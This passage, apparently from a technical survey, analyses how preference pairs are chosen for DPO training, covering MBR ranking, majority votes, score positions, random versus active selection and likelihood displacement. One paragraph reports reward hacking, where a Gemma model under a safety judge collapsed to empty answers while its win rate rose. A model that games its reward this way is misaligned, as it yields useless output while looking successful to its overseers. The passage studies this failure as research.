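| Ranks with a stride: for 8 candidates, 1 with 3, 3 with 5, 5 with 7 | 3 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

The stride increased with the size of the candidate pool, from 2 to 4 to 8. With 32 candidates, pairing consecutive ranks produced 31 times as many pairs as best–worst selection but less than a fifth of the improvement. The other three schemes gave similar results. Yang and colleagues report one figure per setting, so differences of half a point may be due to chance.

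Consecutive ranks probably did badly because neighbouring candidates are so similar. If the scores are normally distributed, the average gap between neighbours is 0.41σ with 8 candidates and 0.13σ with 32. Many of those pairs will be in the wrong order or differ in ways no reader would care about. Yang and colleagues introduced the stride so that DPO would not have to learn distinctions between translations of similar rank.

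Best–worst and best–middle–worst are similar partly because of arithmetic. The middle candidate is preferred in one pair and rejected in the other, and because DPO starts by weighting all pairs equally, the two effects cancel at the first training step. The remaining update favours the top candidate over the bottom one. With consecutive ranks, the effects cancel in the same way for every candidate between the top and bottom, so the schemes all start in the same direction. They separate later. One plausible reason, which Yang and colleagues didn't test, is that DPO keeps widening the gaps until each of the 31 neighbouring pairs has a clear margin, which requires a much larger total separation between top and bottom than a single best–worst pair does.

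Yang and colleagues compared the schemes using only BLEURT, the metric that had ranked the translations. For the main experiments, which mostly used best–middle–worst pairs, they also report COMET and BLEU. On the same Chinese-to-English test, training BLOOMZ raised BLEURT to 62.3, close to the 62.5 that the untrained model achieved with full MBR over 32 samples. COMET rose from 76.5 to 77.9 and BLEU from 15.8 to 17.2. Neither metric was used to build the pairs, so these increases are better evidence of improvement than the BLEURT figure.

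The method failed on a version of BLOOMZ-mt that had already received supervised training on French-to-English translation. BLEU fell from 44.2 to 27.3, COMET fell from 86.6 to 83.4, and even BLEURT fell by half a point. Yang and colleagues attribute the BLEU loss to over-generation, meaning the model wrote too much. They also note that MBR had not consistently improved this model's translations, so its rankings gave DPO little to learn from.

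The apparent over-optimisation at β = 0.1 came from a test in which they trained BLOOMZ-mt at five values of β, using stride pairs from 8 candidates:

| β | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

A developer who tuned β on BLEURT alone would choose 0.3, where the two held-out metrics, COMET and BLEU, are well below their starting values. Both are highest at 0.9, where BLEURT has gained only 1.5 points.

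Yang and colleagues collected no human ratings and relied on earlier work in which human judges preferred translations chosen by MBR with BLEURT. But those judges saw translations selected from the outputs of a model that had not been trained on the metric. A model trained at β = 0.1 can write text that the original model would almost never produce, and the earlier finding may not hold for such text. Yang and colleagues also warn that BLEURT might reward agreement among similar translations that are all undesirable.

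### Majority votes as preference labels

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, built pairs by voting on the final answers to reasoning problems. They sampled eight solutions per problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and counted how many reached each answer. A solution with the most common answer became the winner, and one with the rarest answer became the loser. They dropped a problem if fewer than half of its solutions gave the most common answer.

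Unlike standard DPO, this loss weights each pair by its score gap, which is the difference in vote share. A pair with 7 votes against 1 has a weight of 0.75, and a pair with 4 against 2 has a weight of 0.25. On school mathematics problems, accuracy after one round was 61.0% with these weights and 58.5% with equal weights.

Two rounds of training on pairs chosen by vote raised accuracy on these problems from 41.2% to 63.9%. Part of that gain may come from learning the task's format, because the starting model had no instruction training. Training on pairs built from the correct answers gave nearly the same accuracy, 64.3%, while pairs built from the top and bottom scores of a reward model gave only 50.1%. On logic puzzles, which the reward model had not been trained on, one round with its pairs left accuracy almost unchanged at about 11%, while one round with votes raised it to 17.0%.

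Votes worked here because agreement was a good guide to correctness. Prasad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between vote share and accuracy. They also varied the required vote share on harder, competition-style problems, where the untrained model scored 14.5%. A higher threshold gave cleaner labels, but this helped only while there were enough pairs to train on. At a threshold of 10%, they had 6,700 pairs, winners were correct more often than losers by 18 percentage points, and the trained model scored 15.4%. At 50%, they had 1,800 pairs, a difference of 57 points and a score of 17.4%. At 70%, the difference grew to 68 points, but only 700 pairs were left and the score dropped to 14.8%.

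Each round made the models more consistent, which left fewer disagreements to learn from. To find losers, Prasad and colleagues had to sample eight more solutions at a higher temperature. On the school problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 61.0% to 63.9% in the second round, but that of an eight-way vote stayed at about 71%. This suggests that the second round mostly taught the model to give, on its first attempt, the answer that would have won the vote. If that answer is wrong, training makes it more common and raises its vote share, so the vote alone can't reveal the problem.

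### Averaging repeated scores and runs

A language model acting as judge may give the same output a 6 on one reading and an 8 on the next. Suppose its scores for each output have a standard deviation of 1, and two candidates have long-run averages one point apart. If the judge scores each candidate once, it puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time. Averaging four scores per candidate lowers this to 8%, and averaging sixteen to 0.2%.

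Averaging removes only noise, so a judge's bias towards long answers would remain. Repeating a metric such as BLEURT has no benefit, because it returns the same number each time.

Repeated scoring also uses calls to the judge that could have gone towards more candidates. Let σ_q be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates, σ_e that of the judge's noise, and m the number of times the judge scores each candidate. If both are normally distributed and the judge has no bias, the winner's expected quality lies above the pool's average by

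$$
e_n\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2/m}},
$$

where e_n is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Suppose the developer can afford 16 calls per prompt. When the noise is as large as the spread in quality, scoring 16 candidates once gives an expected gain of 1.25σ_q, and scoring 8 candidates twice gives 1.16σ_q. The order reverses when the noise is three times as large, with gains of 0.56σ_q and 0.61σ_q. Unless the judge is very noisy, then, more candidates are the better purchase, though this ignores the cost of generating them.

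There is little direct evidence on pairs built from repeated scores of the same output. The closest comparison seems to be in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). Its judge, Prometheus, is a 7-billion-parameter model that grades answers from 1 to 5, with or without a reference answer. In one set-up, Prometheus graded each of 12 candidates once, without a reference. In the other, it graded each candidate several times, using each of the other candidates in turn as the reference, and the average grade was the candidate's score. Both set-ups paired the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest and ran three rounds of DPO, with 3,000 new prompts per round.

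After one round, the models trained on averaged grades and on single grades performed about equally well. After three, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on averaged grades had a length-controlled win rate of 8.9% against GPT-4's answers, compared with 6.4% for the model trained on single grades and 5.2% before training. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 15.3%, 12.8% and 8.2%. GPT-4o judged the answers, while a different judge was used to build the pairs.

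Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. A judge may grade more accurately when it has another answer to compare with, and averaging may smooth out its individual errors. They tested neither. Ties could be a third explanation. With 12 candidates and only five whole-number grades, at least three candidates must share a grade, so the choice of winner or loser from single grades will often be arbitrary. Having the judge grade each candidate several times without a reference and averaging those grades would help to separate these effects.

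In their tests of MBR without training, the results depended on the similarity measure. Across five models, choosing the most central of 30 candidates by shared words raised the average win rate by 1.3 points over the model's default output, which suggests that centrality carries some information about quality even when the metric doesn't depend on the task. With the Prometheus judge, the gain was 3.6 points. Similarity between text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, lowered the win rate by 1.4 points and tended to favour longer answers.

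For agents, the results themselves vary from run to run. Each run gives a separate candidate, so an average over runs describes what the runs share, such as a plan or an opening action. If plans are being compared, the preference pair should contain the two plans rather than transcripts of individual runs. Suppose plan A succeeds 70% of the time and plan B 50%. With one run of each, half the comparisons are ties, and B is ahead in 30% of the rest. With ten runs of each, ties fall to 12%, and B is ahead in 14% of the rest. This takes ten times as many runs, which may be practical for a short coding task but not for one that takes hours.

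### Pairing around the middle of the pool

Choosing the candidate whose score is nearest the mean, μ, as the loser trains the model to prefer its best output to a typical one. Xiao and colleagues included such pairs in their comparison. The rule works best when scores cluster around the middle. With a pass/fail metric, it often yields no pair. If three of five candidates pass, for example, μ is 0.6 and the nearest score is 1, so the loser would tie with the winner.

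Splitting the pool at an average score uses more of the candidates. The developer draws winners from the candidates above the average and losers from those below it. With the example scores of 0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.39, the median is 0.70. Setting that candidate aside leaves two possible winners and two possible losers, which form four pairs with an average gap of 0.25. If the pool is split at the mean of 0.66 instead, three candidates are above it and only the outlier is below, so the outlier is the loser in every pair. A median split is therefore safer when a pool contains outliers.

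For five normally distributed scores, a median split that sets the middle candidate aside gives an average gap of 1.66σ between winner and loser, slightly more than the 1.45σ from best selection with a random loser. But the average winner is only 0.83σ above the mean, compared with 1.16σ for best selection. A single faulty top score does less harm because the split uses two candidates as winners, though the model also learns from weaker examples.

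*PowerGenie* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used a median split to train a small model that designs power converters, circuits that change one voltage into another. It ranked 432 existing designs by a figure of merit that rewards efficiency and penalises extra capacitors, then used the upper half as winners and the lower half as losers. DPO, applied after supervised training on the same designs, raised the best figure of merit among 1,000 generated circuits from 0.263 to 0.272, while the share of circuits that worked fell from 40.2% to 37.7%.

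The figure of merit applies only to working circuits, so the winners and losers presumably both worked, and the model could not learn from these pairs to avoid broken designs. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because the model kept producing similar designs. They used DPO only as a baseline for their own method and tried no other way of forming pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the result comes from the median split.

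## Pairing the highest score with the lowest

Extreme selection, which pairs the top scorer with the bottom one, remains common for small pools. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, the developers sample four candidates per prompt, use a judge model to grade most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and pair the highest-graded candidate with the lowest. If several candidates share the lowest grade, up to two of them become losers. The developers discard any pair in which one output is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

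The argument for the rule is that the metric is unlikely to misorder two outputs whose scores are far apart. With very large pools, however, the lowest-scoring output can be a poor choice for the rejected output.

### How often the metric gets the order right

Write the score again as s = q + e, quality plus error, and suppose that both parts are normally distributed and independent. Let ρ be the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. A candidate that scores one point above μ is then, on average, only ρ points better than the average candidate, and the rest of its lead is error. For a pair with score gap Δ, the expected difference in quality is ρΔ. Each candidate's true quality remains uncertain, with variance ρ(1 − ρ)σ², and the difference between two candidates has twice that variance. The chance that the winner really is better is therefore

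$$
P(q_w>q_l)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\,\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2\rho(1-\rho)}}\right).
$$

When half the variance is error, ρ is ½ and the formula reduces to Φ(Δ/(√2 σ)). For the top and bottom of five candidates, the average gap is 2.33σ. Dividing by √2 gives 1.64, and 95% of a normal curve lies below that point. The other losers give lower figures:

| Loser paired with the top scorer of five | Average gap | Chance that the order is right |
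|---|---|---|
| Bottom scorer | 2.33σ | 95% |
| Random other candidate | 1.45σ | 85% |
| Candidate nearest the average | 1.16σ | 79% |
| Second-highest scorer | 0.67σ | 68% |

These percentages apply to a prompt with an average gap. Gaps vary between prompts, and a narrow gap lowers accuracy more than a wide one raises it. Over many prompts, accuracy averages about 92% for the bottom scorer, 78% for the candidate nearest the average and 67% for the second-highest scorer.

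Error could plausibly account for half the variance in a learned metric's scores. Such a metric would order two random candidates correctly 75% of the time, which is close to the 73% of summary pairs on which Liu and colleagues' labelling model agreed with people. If quality accounted for only a fifth of the variance, the metric would order the highest- and lowest-scoring of five candidates correctly 79% of the time, and the top two 59% of the time. A worse metric therefore makes a wide score gap more necessary, though it also makes every label less reliable.

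The calculation fails if a metric is occasionally very wrong. For example, if an answer-checker cannot parse a correct solution, extreme selection would always make that solution the loser.

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result about pairs chosen from a very large pool. Suppose a preference model's estimate of the chance that one output beats another is always within ε of the true probability. As the pool grows, the pair that the model ranks most confidently is correctly labelled with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This is because a pair whose order is beyond doubt gets an estimate of at least 1 − ε, so the selected pair's estimate must be at least that high, and its true probability can be at most ε below its estimate. With ε = 0.05, the label is correct with probability at least 90%.

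The assumption is demanding because the error limit has to hold for every possible pair, including pairs of strange outputs. If the model is badly wrong about even one kind of output, ε is large and the guarantee is weak. Pace and colleagues also added filters that kept only the pairs ranked with the most confidence and removed outputs with low probability under the language model. The second filter would probably remove some of the strangest text at the bottom of a large pool.

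They used the pairs to train reward models, with 64 candidates per prompt in most experiments. The added pairs raised accuracy on human preferences by up to about 2.3%, whereas earlier work had found a gain of roughly 1% from doubling the human data. The added pairs helped more when the initial reward model was better. Extreme pairs may suit a reward model better than they suit a model trained to generate text, because a reward model needs to recognise bad outputs as well as good ones.

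Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, give a separate argument for a wide gap, based on the first DPO step. Let g_w and g_l be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make the winner and the loser more probable. The first step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. Estimated from the same pair, the direction that raises expected quality is q_w g_w + q_l g_l. If g_w and g_l are perpendicular and have the same squared length C, then

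$$
(q_w g_w+q_l g_l)\cdot(g_w-g_l)=C\,(q_w-q_l).
$$

The first step helps more as the difference in quality grows. But the assumption that the gradients are equal in length is doubtful for extreme pairs, since text with very low probability under the model tends to produce larger gradients. Jin and colleagues criticised a different kind of extreme selection, which pairs outputs by their probability under the model and ignores their quality.

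### Xiao and colleagues' experiments

Xiao and colleagues ran the most detailed test of score positions. Their four models were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each fine-tuned on chat data, and the instruction-tuned releases of both. The reward model ArmoRM scored outputs for prompts from UltraFeedback, a public data set. After DPO, they evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of another model.

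With small pools, extreme selection worked well. These are length-controlled win rates, in per cent:

| Model | Before DPO | Best and worst of 2 | Best and worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 7.50 | 10.69 | 16.58 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 6.90 | 15.12 | 16.03 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 31.86 | 45.23 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.63 | 21.97 | 30.96 |

Going from two candidates to five improved every model. Five candidates widen the average gap between the highest and lowest scores from 1.13σ to 2.33σ, but they also raise the highest score, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two changes mattered.

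Larger pools did not steadily improve the win rate. For the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fluctuated as the pool grew, with 46.88% at 20 candidates, 42.98% at 60 and 42.01% at 400, although the training loss fell further with larger pools. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the win rate improved slightly and then declined.

To find out which candidates made good pairs, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 outputs per prompt and calculated the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of their scores. From each set they picked seven candidates: the lowest scorer, the highest scorer, and those nearest μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven can be paired in 21 ways, with the higher scorer as the winner. They built a data set for each kind of pair and trained all four models on each, which made 84 trained models.

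Training worked best when the chosen output had the maximum score or a score near μ + 2σ, and when the rejected output was the one nearest μ − 2σ. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave the best results in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pair gave a win rate of 48.18%, compared with 34.63% for pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ.

They then repeated 11 of the 21 pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt:

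| Loser | Winner: maximum | Winner: nearest μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| Nearest μ − 2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| Nearest μ − σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| Nearest μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| Nearest μ + σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| Nearest μ + 2σ | 28.42 | – |

All of these beat the untrained model's 23.75%. The baseline of 16.58% in the published 400-sample results appears to be a copying error, because it is the other Llama model's score after training on the best and worst of five.

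With 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, and Xiao and colleagues report one result per setting. The difference between 49.09% and 50.71% could therefore be chance, as could most of the differences between losers at μ, μ − σ and μ − 2σ. The drop from μ − 2σ to the minimum is less likely to be chance, since it is 7 points with one winner and 11 with the other, and in the 200-sample experiment it was 5 points, from 48.12% to 43.11%.

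### Why the lowest scorer did badly

The width of the gap does not explain the drop. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 400 is on average about 2.97σ above μ, and the lowest is equally far below. Pairing the maximum with μ − 2σ therefore gives the same average gap, almost 5σ, as pairing μ + 2σ with the minimum. Yet the first pairing produced a win rate of 49.09% and the second 39.35%.

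With the two pairings that use the minimum excluded, a wider gap raised the win rate up to about 3σ and then made little difference. Gaps of about 1σ gave win rates of 28% to 35%, gaps of about 2σ gave 42% to 47%, and gaps of 3σ or more gave 48% to 51%. This suggests that the problem with the two excluded pairings is the lowest-scoring output itself, rather than the size of the gap.

Ordinary label noise is an unlikely cause. Even if error accounts for half the variance, the formula above gives two outputs 5σ apart a more than 99.9% chance of being in the correct order. Noise may explain part of the poor result at the other end of the table, where the maximum and the candidate nearest μ + 2σ are only about 1σ apart, so roughly a quarter of the pairs would be in the wrong order. Even correctly ordered pairs there train the model away from an output that scores higher than about 98% of what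 it writes.

Xiao and colleagues explain this mathematically. They approximate the expected maximum and minimum as μ ± σ√(2 log n), so the gap is 2σ√(2 log n). They then substitute this gap for r(y_w) − r(y_l) in the DPO loss and argue that, as n grows, the loss flattens out and the model learns less from the pair.

The r in the DPO loss is the model's own log-ratio, β log ρ_θ(y), not the metric's score, so a pair with a metric gap of 5σ starts with the same weight as a pair with a gap of 1σ. Multiplying all the metric's scores by ten would not flatten the loss, because the pairs, and therefore the training, would stay the same.

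A weaker version of the argument may still be right. The lowest of 400 outputs is often the kind of text the model rarely writes, so the model may quickly learn to tell it from the winner and then gain little from the pair. This would fit the low training loss. Jin and colleagues similarly call the least probable output trivially separable from the winner. Xiao and colleagues analysed scores and average training losses. Checking this explanation would also require reading the lowest-scoring outputs and measuring how quickly the model separates each kind of pair.

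They also tried losers further down, nearest μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ, using 200 samples. The win rates were 44.10% and 43.61%, close to the 43.11% for the minimum, and they concluded that going beyond 2σ brings no further benefit. This test adds little, because if the scores are normal, a pool of 200 contains nothing below μ − 3σ for about three prompts in four, and the candidate nearest that position is then the minimum itself. For μ − 4σ it is almost always the minimum, so the three data sets must have been nearly the same. The differences of up to one point between their win rates may only show how much results vary when the training data barely change.

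Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the winner's quality matters most and that a wide gap helps mainly because it tends to come with a better winner. When they held the winners fixed and varied the quality of the losers, results changed little, whereas better winners consistently improved the model. The middle of the 400-sample table fits their finding about losers, since any loser from μ down to μ − 2σ gave nearly the same result. The ends of the table don't fit it, because with the maximum always as winner, the win rate ranged from 28% to 49% depending on the loser. Pan and colleagues allow for one of these exceptions, noting that DPO has little to learn from when winners and losers are too similar.

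Earlier studies disagreed on how wide the score gap should be. Pan and colleagues cite two that favoured larger gaps and two that favoured moderate ones, including the one by Xiao and colleagues. Some of the disagreement may come from pool size, because the worst of 400 outputs can be much stranger than the worst of five, which is usually an ordinary weak answer.

### A remedy for large pools

Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the winner from the whole pool but the loser from a small part of it. For each prompt, the developer:

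1. samples five outputs and makes the lowest scorer the loser;
2. continues sampling until there are n outputs in total;
3. makes the highest scorer of all n the winner.

With n = 5 this is ordinary extreme selection. As n grows, the winner keeps improving while the loser stays the same. Performance rose for all four models as n went from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, Skywork, performance rose and then levelled off. The versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way also scored at least as well as the original on four academic benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics and truthfulness.

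The worst of five samples is meant to approximate the candidate nearest μ − 2σ, but its expected score is μ − 1.16σ, much closer to μ − σ. It falls below μ − 2σ for only about one prompt in nine. The gap hardly matters in practice, because the 400-sample results are nearly flat between μ and μ − 2σ. The remedy probably works because it avoids the bottom of a large pool. Many other rules would do that too, such as choosing the loser at random from the lower half, though Xiao and colleagues didn't test this one.

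The gain is modest for the amount of sampling. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so drawing 200 samples per prompt would produce nearly 13 million outputs, compared with 320,000 at five per prompt. Most of the improvement in the winner's score comes well before the 200th sample.

The gain looks even smaller when compared with earlier work. Meng, Xia and Chen, who introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, had reported a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% for the same Llama model after ordinary DPO with the best and worst of five samples. Xiao and colleagues compare this with 49.1% for their own method with 400 samples, a lead of less than one point. Their figure matches the result for pairing the maximum with the candidate nearest μ − 2σ, so it doesn't appear to come from the worst-of-five remedy. The lead was larger in the plain win rate (50.2% against 47.5%) and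 on Arena-Hard, another test that uses a model as judge (37.3% against 35.2%).

When Xiao and colleagues ran DPO on the best and worst of five samples, the model's win rate was 45.23%, three points below what Meng and colleagues reported for much the same recipe. Small differences in how two groups train a model can therefore matter about as much as the choice of rejected response. SimPO with five samples scored 53.7% in the original SimPO paper, higher than any DPO model in the 400-sample table, but 44.6% when Xiao and colleagues trained it on the best and worst of 400.

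All the win rates come from automatic judges, which may share some of the reward model's biases, so a higher win rate could partly reflect those biases instead of better answers. The length correction removes one of them. Human ratings of a few of the trained models, such as those that used the minimum and those that used μ − 2σ, would show whether people also see a difference. The comparison should also be repeated at several values of β, because the effect of a low-scoring rejected answer may depend on how far β lets the model move. Xiao and colleagues used 0.01 for three of the models and 0.1 for the fourth.

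### Careful selection against random pairs

If a wide range of rejected outputs works about equally well, choosing pairs at random might work just as well. Two papers from 2026 compared careful selection with random or arbitrary pairs and reached different conclusions.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares two ways of choosing pairs from new candidates that the model generated throughout training. One method picked pairs at random. The other, active preference learning, first chose the prompts on which the model's outputs were most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest difference in the model's implicit reward, the log-ratio that appears in the DPO loss. With both methods, a judge labelled the chosen pairs, and the same judge later compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The experiments covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters, several judges and three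 random seeds per setting.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. When GPT-5 judged a 7-billion-parameter model, random pairs gave a win rate of 54.7%, compared with 49.0% for actively selected pairs. Two smaller versions of GPT-5 gave similar differences. Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

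Active selection seemed to help in some unstable settings and hurt in others. On a harmlessness task with a weak reward model as judge, random selection lowered the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on standard benchmarks by an average of 12.4 points, while active selection lowered it by only 0.4. The standard deviation across the three random-selection runs was 14 points, which suggests that only one run collapsed. With the same judge on a general instruction task, a Llama model's accuracy rose by 1.1 points with random pairs and fell by 9.4 with selected ones. With three runs per setting, it is hard to say which method is safer.

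A model's win rate under a judge can rise even while the model collapses. In one Gemma run, judged by a safety reward model called Beaver, the average answer started at 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. Over the same period, the win rate rose from 50% to over 70%. This is reward hacking, and it presumably worked because an empty answer can't contain anything harmful.

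These experiments provide less evidence about extreme selection by metric score. Active selection chose pairs with wide differences in the model's own implicit reward, and the judge then scored only those pairs. A wide difference in implicit reward shows that training has changed the two outputs' probabilities by different amounts, but one output may not be much better than the other.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* gives a more favourable account of careful selection. It treats the choice of pairs as an experimental design problem, in which a developer can afford N labels and wants to learn as much as possible from them. Let J be the objective behind DPO, expected reward minus the KL penalty. With enough labels and under certain conditions on the model, the trained model falls short of the best possible J by at most

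$$
\frac{C}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\right),
$$

where C is a constant. The matrix I measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a change in each direction of its parameters. The matrix Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction, and Σ† is its inverse, restricted to the directions that comparisons can reveal. The trace, tr, adds up the results. It is large when the pairs reveal little about a direction that strongly affects the outputs. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form, so no other way of learning from the same pairs can do much better.

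If the model assigns equal probability to three outputs, A, B and C, spreading the labels evenly over all three pairs gives a trace of 2/3. Comparing only A with B and B with C gives 8/9, so the developer needs a third more labels for the same bound. Comparing only A with B gives no information about C. Extreme selection is similar, since it makes one comparison per prompt and ignores the middle of the pool. The model can learn about middling outputs only from other prompts.

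The best choice of pairs depends on the ideal model's parameters, which are unknown in advance. A developer can use the starting model's parameters instead and choose the pairs before collecting any labels. In simulations, this method did almost as well as the true optimum and better than uniform sampling. Comparing outputs to which the starting model assigned high probability did poorly.

The paper also tests the method on language models. In one experiment, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 175 comparisons, one per prompt. The method chose each pair from eight candidates, and the trained model balanced reward and KL divergence better than a model trained on arbitrary pairs. In a second experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter model learned from 50% or 60% of a pool of 160,800 human-labelled pairs. At all three sampling temperatures tested, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's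 answers more often when the method had chosen the pairs.

The design method selects pairs that together cover many directions, while active selection picks the pair with the widest difference each time and may keep choosing similar ones. The design experiments also used a set of candidates fixed before training, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* generated new ones as the model changed. New candidates may already provide much of the variety that careful selection would add. The design theory also assumes that labels are expensive and somewhat random. Saving labels matters less with an automatic metric, which can score the whole pool cheaply and gives the same label every time.

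Ge and colleagues' work on choosing tools comes closest to a direct test of extreme selection by metric score. Keeping only the pairs with the widest gap worked better than a loose filter. Their check on tool calls is reliable, which favours a wide gap, and they used six candidates per prompt, too few to produce the kind of rare output that can rank last in a pool of 400.

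## What preference training learns from a pair

Once a selection rule has picked a winner and a loser, what the model learns from them depends on the gradient of the DPO loss. For a single pair, the formula that Pan and colleagues take from the original DPO paper gives this direction of change:

$$
-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\;\mathrm{sigmoid}(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad m=\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(y_l).
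$$

The bracketed term raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The sigmoid in front weights the pair according to m, which measures how far training has moved the winner ahead of the loser since the start.

Suppose a toy model can write only three answers. The winner and the loser each have a probability of 30%, and a third answer, which appears in no pair, has a probability of 40%. Each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit. β is 0.1 and the learning rate is 2. At the start m is 0 and the weight is 0.5, so the first step raises the winner's logit by 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1 and lowers the loser's by the same amount. The probabilities become 33.1%, 27.1% and 39.9%, m rises to 0.2, and the weight falls to 0.495.

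The weight drops to 0.27 when m reaches 10 and to 0.05 when it reaches 30. Because m adds up over a whole answer, a gap of 30 between two 300-token answers takes an average shift of only 0.1 per token. An easy pair therefore reaches that gap quickly and afterwards contributes about a tenth of what it did at first. A pair that the model now ranks the wrong way round gains weight, to 0.73 when m is −10. Some of those pairs are hard but correct, while others were put in the wrong order by the metric. As the easy pairs lose weight, the wrongly ordered pairs make up more of the remaining weight.

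What the two outputs share contributes about equally to both terms in the bracket and cancels, leaving their differences. If the winner is correct and has bullet points, and the loser is wrong and has none, training on the pair favours both correctness and bullet points, and only other pairs can separate the two.

### How the winner can become less probable

In the toy model, each answer had its own logit. A real network shares its parameters among all outputs, so the winner's probability can fall even while the gap grows.

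Suppose the same model has one adjustable parameter, a bonus added to an answer's logit for every bullet point. The loser has no bullet points, the winner has one and the third answer has five. The same training step raises the bonus by 0.1, so the winner's logit goes up by 0.1 and the third answer's by 0.5. This lowers the loss, as it should, but it also raises the probability of the third answer, which nobody scored, to 51.1%. The winner falls from 30% to 25.7%, and the loser falls further, to 23.2%.

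The general condition is short. Let g_w and g_l again be the parameter directions that make the winner and the loser more probable. To a first approximation, one step changes the gap in proportion to |g_w − g_l|², which is never negative. It changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to

$$
|g_w|^2-g_w\cdot g_l ,
$$

which is negative when the two directions are similar and the loser's is longer. Very improbable text tends to have long gradients, so this might be part of the reason that the lowest scorers from large pools made poor losers in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Checking it would mean tracking the winners' probabilities during those runs.

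Razin and colleagues (2025) called this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, which Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) credit in *ECHO* as the early account of it. Razin and colleagues could predict which data sets were at risk by measuring how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. Two other accounts from 2025 help explain the mechanism. One proves that losses based on the gap tie the winner's and loser's gradients together. The other, by Ren and Sutherland, finds that lowering the probability of the loser's tokens shifts probability towards tokens the model already favoured.

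Displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to other answers that are just as good. It mattered in Pang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where adding a term that kept the winners probable raised accuracy by more than ten points.

### ECHO and vocabulary collapse

In Li and colleagues' main experiment, most of the displaced probability went to a single meaningless token. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. On 600 new lists, the trained model ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time. Yet after 504 steps, 89% of the probability that training had taken from other tokens had gone to the string "textt", and 96% of the generated text was degenerate, mostly that string repeated. The log-probability of the preferred responses had dropped by 11 per token, which makes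 each token about 58,000 times less likely.

The cause was a shift in the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes the next token's probabilities. Training added nearly the same vector to this state at every position, for every prompt, and for both preferred and rejected responses. In four runs that collapsed, this shared shift lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by no more than 2.7. The shift therefore has little effect on a loss that depends only on the gap, so training with such a loss does little to correct it.

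Li and colleagues provide good evidence that the shift causes the collapse. Adding the shift to an untrained base model reproduced the collapse, but adding random vectors of the same length did not. When they removed the shift from the rejected side of the loss in the Llama 2 run, the model didn't collapse. A term rewarding a high probability for the preferred response, like the one Pang and colleagues used, did not prevent the collapse.

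This may not fully apply to DPO. The collapse appeared in 14 of 17 base models, but under a loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no reference model. Ordinary DPO also produced a shared shift, but no collapse, even with three times the basic training budget. Li and colleagues attribute this to how soon each loss stops driving updates. DPO sums over tokens, so a small shift per token is enough to make a pair's gradient negligible, while a loss based on averages keeps driving updates until the average itself has moved a long way. Adding a reference model to the averaged loss did not help. SimPO, the variant without a reference model, caused collapse in two base models at triple the budget, but not when training began from a public fine-tuned model with the official recipe.

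In 17 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked unseen responses more accurately also tended to write text that scored below the base model's more often, as judged by two public reward models. A developer who selects a model only by how accurately it ranks new pairs could therefore choose one that writes worse.

### Whether the winner or the loser matters more

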